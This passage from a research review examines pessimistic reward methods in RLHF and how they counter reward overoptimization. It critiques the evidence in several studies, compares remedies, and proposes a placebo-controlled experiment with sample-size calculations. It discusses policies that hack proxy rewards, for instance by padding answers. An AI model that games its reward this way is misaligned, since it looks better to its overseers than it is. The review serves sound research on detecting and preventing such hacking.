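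The experiments concern stability more than overoptimization. Sakhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on held-out ones. Their version kept improving when β was small or the responses were up to 256 updates old, while OAPL became unstable. However, they ran OAPL with a single temperature, although its developers had found separate temperatures necessary.

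The analysis suggests that an objective like this one can be a misleading baseline for testing an adversary, because it is already cautious. If adding a worst-case reward to it makes only a small difference, that difference would understate what the adversary could add to a less cautious objective.

### When more caution seems to make things worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative starting point led to more overoptimization in later training, which suggests that staying close to a trusted policy is not enough to prevent it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three levels of conservatism (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by summing the gap between proxy reward and accuracy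 over the online run, counting only the steps where the gap was positive. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The evidence for this is thin. Sahoo and colleagues report one result per value of β, with no error bars, although the protocol they recommend calls for at least three seeds. They describe the perfect rank correlation as significant at the 5% level, but three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

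The measure is also unreliable. It divides proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values plus a tiny constant, then subtracts accuracy from proxy reward. In the run with the lowest β, this gap fell to about −3 million. That could happen if the first accuracy reading was zero, because the divisor would then be about 10⁻⁷ and a later accuracy of 36% would become about 3 million. The gap was negative for most of the run, meaning accuracy had risen more than proxy reward on this scale. A total that leaves out the steps with a negative gap is therefore weak evidence of how much hacking occurred.

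The mechanism that Sahoo and colleagues propose is also poorly supported. They argue that a high β narrows the range of the policy's outputs, which pushes it toward responses on which the reward models are unreliable. But the three starting policies had nearly identical entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one wrote responses closest to the reward models' training data. In their appendix, they derive that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition they meant to prove. The runs also differed in their online phase, because its penalty scaled with β.

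Even if this result were solid, it wouldn't count against pessimism about rewards. A high β in DPO keeps the policy close to its reference, regardless of the preference data for any particular response. Online training then maximized a plain average of three reward models, without a deduction for their disagreement. The study therefore tests the effect of keeping the policy close to a reference before the reward models are used.

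### Good behavior from the wrong reward

Offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior, offers a clearer case of pessimism that works without improving the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained pessimistic algorithms on standard benchmarks with deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero everywhere or the true reward with its sign reversed. The resulting policies still performed well on many of the datasets.

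They argue that pessimism favors policies that stay, over the long run, in situations the data cover. If the data come from a walking robot and each recording ends when the robot falls, a policy that avoids unrecorded situations must keep the robot upright, even if the reward is meaningless. The protection comes from pessimism combined with the bias in the data, and it depends little on a correct reward.

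This result makes it harder to choose between pessimism and regularization as the explanation. The algorithms use information about where data are missing, so their regularizing effect isn't incidental. But they can't have succeeded by identifying which rewards were too high, since all the rewards were wrong. A pessimistic method can therefore score well without having corrected the reward.

The parallel with RLHF is limited because offline datasets often contain nearly optimal behavior, so a policy can score well just by staying close to them. A language model that stays close to its reference policy only performs about as well as that policy. Staying near the data could explain why PET's policy didn't collapse without a KL penalty, but its 15-point improvement over the untrained model had to come from an informative reward.

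### Different remedies, similar scores

Ono and colleagues did a set of runs, all with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR. The runs show that we can infer little about the cause of a final score from the score alone.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain, at the end | 21.0% |
| Plain, at its best point | 55.8% |
| Plain, with a reward model retrained during the run | 57.6% |
| Sign robustness | 60.0% |
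| Sign robustness, with a retrained reward model | 62.3% |

Early stopping limits how far the policy optimizes, retraining keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current responses, and sign robustness changes which responses the policy learns from. Each recovers between 35 and 39 points. A developer in this setting could have used any of them and got a similar policy, at least by this measure.

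Combining two remedies doesn't show whether they work in the same way. If retraining and sign robustness had independent, additive effects, the combination would have reached about 97%, but the single run that combined them reached 62.3%. The two may share a mechanism, or each may remove the collapse in a different way and leave the other little to fix. An adversary that adds nothing to a well-regularized run could be redundant for either reason.

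A substitute that matches a pessimistic method on one task may also fall behind on another, where the reward model makes different errors. On TL;DR with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, BSPO finished more than 11 points ahead of both sign robustness and plain training. Of the three, only BSPO checks whether the reward model's training data cover a response, so information about missing data may have helped here. The advantage didn't carry over to AlpacaFarm, where BSPO finished below the untrained policy at both model sizes.

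## An experiment that would separate the causes

Different remedies can end with similar win rates, so an experiment to separate the causes needs versions of training that keep the adversary's side effects but remove its information about which rewards are unreliable. Researchers would first have to decide which gain to explain, because "gain" can refer to four different quantities.

### Four quantities called the gain

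The table defines the four quantities and applies them to the three-response example, starting from β = 1. One column shows a selective correction, which lowers C's reward by 4. The other shows pure shrinkage, which halves every reward.

| Quantity | Definition | C lowered by 4 | Reward halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at fixed hyperparameters | Adversarial minus plain, with the same β, learning rate and number of steps | 1.45 | 0.67 |
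| Gain at matched KL | Adversarial minus plain, at the same divergence | 0.77 | 0 |
| Gain over the best-tuned plain baseline | Best adversarial policy minus best plain policy, each with its own settings | 0.90 | 0 |
| Frontier dominance | Whether the adversarial frontier is higher at every divergence that both methods reach | Yes | No, the frontiers coincide |

With C lowered and a tiny β, the policy always gives B and scores 1. The plain method never scores above the untrained policy's 0.1, and the 0.90 is the difference between 1 and 0.1.

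A developer deciding whether to use an adversary needs to know the gain over the best-tuned plain baseline. The gain at fixed hyperparameters can be much larger. For PET, it was more than 33 points without a KL penalty, but 0.6 over the ordinary recipe. Frontier dominance is the most demanding of the four, and a method can be worth using without it, because if two frontiers cross, the one with the higher peak still contains the better policy.

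### KL divergence as a mediator

In mediation analysis, which studies how a treatment produces its effect, a mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Here the adversary is the treatment, gold reward is the outcome and KL divergence is a mediator:

- adversary → which responses the policy favors → gold reward
- adversary → KL divergence → gold reward
- chance events in training → both KL divergence and gold reward

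The direct effect is the part of the gain that remains when divergence is held constant, and the indirect effect is the part due to the change in divergence. With C lowered by 4, the direct effect is 0.77 at 0.16 nats but 1.82 at 0.77 nats. One matched comparison can't summarize a direct effect that varies this much, so researchers should report it at every divergence by plotting both frontiers.

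Comparing policies at equal KL divergence can understate the effect of pessimism. If an adversary correctly lowers the reward of strange responses, training pushes the policy toward them less, and its divergence falls. The matched comparison leaves out this reduction, even though it is a benefit of the corrected reward.

Matching runs by their final divergence can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all runs, with or without an adversary, learn to pad their answers, which adds 5 nats of divergence and lowers win rate by 2 points. Suppose also that the adversary removes 5 nats and has no effect on quality. Plain runs end at 20 nats, or 25 with padding, and adversarial runs end at 15, or 20 with padding. A researcher who selects the runs that ended at 20 nats will compare plain runs without padding to adversarial runs with it, and wrongly conclude that the adversary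 lowers win rate by 2 points. Statisticians call this collider bias. To avoid it, researchers can train every run until it reaches the same divergence and average all of them.

Researchers can't set the divergence directly, though. They can limit it by raising β, lowering the learning rate or stopping sooner, but these methods don't always give the same quality at the same divergence. For example, Ackermann and colleagues got higher gold reward at a given divergence when they periodically reset the reference policy. The direct effect therefore depends on how researchers hold divergence constant.

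A similar regression could instead adjust for KL divergence statistically, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did for response length. That paper treated length as a mediator of a judge model's preferences and fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. Before the adjustment, asking one model for concise or verbose answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment is imperfect even for length, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) measured the swing from 23% to 29% mentioned earlier with the adjustment already applied.

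The regression also needs data from both methods at similar values of the mediator, an assumption statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this assumption. No ordinary run came near the 114 nats of PET's unpenalized run, so a regression on those runs would extrapolate.

### The arms

All arms should start from the same checkpoint and use an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by each group's spread, such as PPO with the KL penalty inside the reward. Dividing would cancel any rescaling of the reward and could magnify a tiny random signal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) rewarded agents for predicting their next observation and trained them with GRPO, which does divide by the spread. Cutting the reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages.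 In groups where every attempt failed, small bonuses and penalties were the only differences left to normalize. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives a similar effect for groups whose answers all agree.

The controls are easier to define if an adversarial reward is split, as before, into a shrunken plain reward, αr + c, and a remainder, e.

- Full method: the adversary as published, trained with several KL penalties.
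- Swept penalty: the plain reward r, trained with the same set of KL penalties.
- Peak stop: the plain checkpoint with the highest gold reward. Researchers should choose it on one set of prompts and score it on another, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high.
- Rescaled reward: r multiplied at each step by the ratio of the adversarial reward's spread to its own.
- Matched noise: r plus fresh random noise with the same variance as e.
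- Shuffled penalties: αr + c + e, with the values of e exchanged among the responses to each prompt.
- Frozen adversary: an adversary trained against the initial policy and then left unchanged.
- Random direction: reward weights moved as far as the adversary moves them, inside the same confidence set, but without reference to the current policy.
- Matched learning rate: r with a learning rate that makes the KL divergence between successive policies equal to the full method's.
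- Extra training: a plain reward model that receives the adversary's additional data and compute but not the adversarial term.

Shuffling whole penalties instead of e would change the size of the reward differences. Suppose plain rewards have a variance of 1, penalties have a variance of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.8 because high-scoring responses tend to get large penalties. Subtracting the real penalties leaves a variance of 0.45, but subtracting shuffled ones leaves 1.25. The shuffled arm would then have a weaker effective KL penalty than the full method. Shuffling only e keeps the variance at 0.45 on average. The shuffle should also move every value, since an ordinary random permutation leaves an average of one response per group with its own e.

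A 7-billion-parameter reward model typically has embeddings of 4,096 dimensions. A direction drawn at random from AdvPO's ellipsoid would typically change the reward gap between two responses by only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the largest change the ellipsoid allows, so the random-direction arm would hardly differ from plain training. Researchers could instead replace g, the policy's average drift in AdvPO's formula, with the embedding difference between two responses to an unrelated prompt. The weights would still move to the boundary of the ellipsoid, but in a direction that changes the rewards of real responses.

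An adversary's penalties may grow during training, so a placebo's penalties should follow the same schedule. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a design from animal-learning research called the yoked pair, in which two copies of one language model receive the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on its own answers. In the same way, a placebo run could replay the penalty sizes from a paired adversarial run.

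### What each cause predicts

The next table shows how much of the full method's gain at fixed hyperparameters each arm should reproduce if a single cause produced the whole gain. "All" includes nearly all, and "none" includes very little. "Smaller steps" means that successive updates partly cancel because the reward keeps changing, and "early stop" means that training runs for fewer steps because the adversary uses some of the compute.

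| Arm | Pessimism | Shrinkage | Noise | Smaller steps | Early stop | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swept penalty, at its best | Part | All | All | All | All | Part |
| Peak stop | Part | All | All | All | All | Part |
| Rescaled reward | Part | All | None | None | None | Part |
| Matched noise | None | None | All | Part | None | None |
| Shuffled penalties | Part | All | All | Part | None | Part |
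| Frozen adversary | Part | Part | None | None | None | Part |
| Random direction | None | None | Part | All | None | None |
| Matched learning rate | Part | Part | None | All | None | Part |
| Extra training | None | None | None | None | None | All |

A placebo can reproduce part of the gain even when pessimism caused all of it, because a selective correction usually also changes the spread of rewards. Lowering C by 4 reduces the spread under the reference policy to 65% of its original value. Rescaling the plain reward by that factor raises true reward from −0.94 to −0.45, about a third of the gain. Researchers should therefore compare the full method with the placebo, rather than rely on whether the placebo improves on plain training.

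Among these arms, only extra training can distinguish pessimism from a better reward estimate. For ensembles, another arm could also distinguish them by training on the optimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, which adds the variance term instead of subtracting it. If the gain came from averaging the members, most of it should remain when the sign changes. If it came from pessimism, the optimistic arm should do worse than the plain average.

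Several causes will probably operate at once. The difference between the full method and the shuffled arm measures the value of matching each penalty to the right response, plus any improvement in the reward estimate. The extra-training arm roughly shows how large that improvement is. These differences needn't add up to the total effect, because one restraint can make another redundant.

### Placebo controls in print

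No published study of pessimistic RLHF appears to have shuffled its uncertainty penalties or replaced them with a random signal of matched size. AdvPO's comparisons removed components but did not scramble any. The closest control in RLHF is the gate that Beigi and colleagues trained on random negatives.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) shows why such a control would be useful. Over four seeds, penalizing disagreement within the ensemble eliminated the overoptimization that occurred with the plain ensemble mean. The paper suggests that the penalty may limit exploration of unusual outputs, both good and bad. A KL penalty can do that too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pattern of disagreement mattered.

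*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a placebo for another kind of reward signal. Its method distributed each response's reward over its tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. The placebo distributed the reward evenly, with the same total reward and KL target. In dialogue, average training reward was 5.78 for ordinary RLHF, 6.55 with attention weights and 6.44 with even weights, so even weights produced 86% of the gain without using the attention weights. On film reviews, even weights did worse than ordinary RLHF (6.60 against 7.21), while attention weights reached 8.32. A placebo result from one task may therefore not hold on another. All of these scores are proxy rewards, not gold rewards.

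In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household with an additional loss for predicting its next observation. The agent completed 68.6% of tasks when the targets were the true observations and 78.8% on average when they were shuffled or random. With a second seed, the figures were 57.9% and 67.9%. The extra updates seem to have acted as a regularizer regardless of their content. The same could be true of an adversary's updates, though this is a preprint by one researcher and it studies agents, not RLHF.

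Two other papers use especially closely matched controls. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) gives extra weight to responses with surprising outcomes, and its control gives the same extra weight to an equal number of randomly chosen responses at every step. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) scrambles a teacher model's labels while preserving the words used and the difficulty of the choices. Researchers could apply the same idea to an adversary by exchanging its penalties only among responses of similar length. If the full method still outperformed this control, its penalties would be doing more than discouraging long answers.

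A placebo can also change the policy by itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint gained 4.5 points of accuracy on average and the other 0.6. With responses from a different source, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. A noise arm therefore needs the untrained policy as a second baseline, and researchers can't apply its result from one starting model to another.

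### How many prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts n needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (ω² + σ_A²/m_A + σ_B²/m_B) / δ²

The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' expected scores. Each σ² is the variance in scores among one model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and each m is the number of answers per prompt.

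If each arm gives one answer per prompt and scores in the two arms are uncorrelated, the bracket reduces to p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the win rates. For win rates of 40% and 40.6%, the bracket is 0.481, so confirming a lead as small as PET's 0.6 points would take n = 7.85 × 0.481/0.006², or about 105,000 independent prompts per arm. Confirming a difference between 40% and 45% would take only about 1,500.

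Giving both arms the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are hard for every policy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), about half the variance for independent scores. If win rates behave similarly, the two comparisons need about 52,000 and 770 prompts.

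Sampling several answers per prompt further reduces the number of prompts needed, particularly when the policies were trained from the same checkpoint. For one such pair on a coding benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed only a sixth as much standard error as randomness in the answers. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts from 52,000 to about 2,800. Each arm would then generate about 100,000 answers, so this would not reduce computation.

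Comparing nine arms with the full method also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by nine, which requires about two-thirds more prompts.

Showing that a placebo matches the full method requires a different test, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance and a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If two arms are truly equal, about 5,100 paired prompts give an 80% chance of showing that they lie within 2 points of each other.

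### Seeds and tuning

More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, the plain runs' peak win rates had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds. At that level, detecting a 0.6-point difference would take about 175 runs per arm, even if each policy were measured perfectly, while detecting a 5-point difference would take about four. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on random seeds that favors Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different variances. The same work warns that bootstrapping a few runs can produce false positives.

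Tuning can create an advantage of similar size. If settings make no real difference but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five settings will score about 2.3 points above average, and the best of twenty about 3.7. A researcher who tried twenty settings for the adversary and five for the baseline would find a lead of about 1.4 points on average, even if the methods were equally good. Each arm should get the same number of trials, and researchers should then retrain the chosen settings with new seeds for the final comparison. Equal trials still favor a method with fewer settings to tune, but developers using that method would have the same advantage.

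### Cost, judges and scale

The full design requires 68 training runs. The full method and the plain reward each need four seeds at each of five KL penalties, for 40 runs, and the seven placebo arms that need their own training add 28 more at four seeds each. (The peak-stop arm reuses plain checkpoints.) The total would be about 15,000 GPU-hours at the 224 GPU-hours that Bukharin and colleagues needed for ordinary RLHF, not counting the compute for any adversary.

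Researchers could reduce the compute required by running the experiment in stages. They should first compare the full method with the swept penalty and the shuffled penalties. If it beats neither, there is no reason to run the other arms. If it beats both, the extra-training arm should come next. Using a small policy would reduce the compute needed at every stage. Four seeds are enough to detect only large effects.

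A more serious objection is that the gold model may share the proxy's errors. If both overrate long answers, gold reward keeps rising as a policy pads its responses, and an adversary that removes the padding appears to make the policy worse. Shared errors are especially likely when both reward models start from the same pretrained model. Separate pretraining may not prevent them, since Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even in ensembles of separately pretrained reward models.

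The experiment therefore needs a second judge with a different base model and different preference data, and researchers shouldn't use that judge for tuning or for choosing checkpoints. Dubois and colleagues found that language-model judges also often give longer responses higher scores, so two judges can agree and both be wrong. Human ratings of a sample would be a further check. Detecting a 5-point difference takes around 770 prompts, so people could rate the two or three most important comparisons but not every arm.

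Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Wang repeated the household experiment with an 8-billion-parameter agent. Training on true observations at full weight now collapsed for two of three seeds, while the third gave the best result with true observations. No run with meaningless targets collapsed. An experiment at 4 billion parameters alone would have missed this risk. Evidence from Coste and colleagues suggests that pessimism about rewards helps best-of-n most when the reward model is small, so a gain at 1 billion parameters could shrink or disappear with a better reward model.

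Researchers could test whether the gain depends on model size by repeating four arms (the full method, swept penalty, shuffled penalties and extra training) at three model sizes, varying the sizes of the reward model and the policy separately. A larger reward model should make fewer errors for an adversary to correct, while a more capable policy may find more of the errors that remain. If both models grew together, these effects could cancel, and a constant gain would be weak evidence about much larger models.
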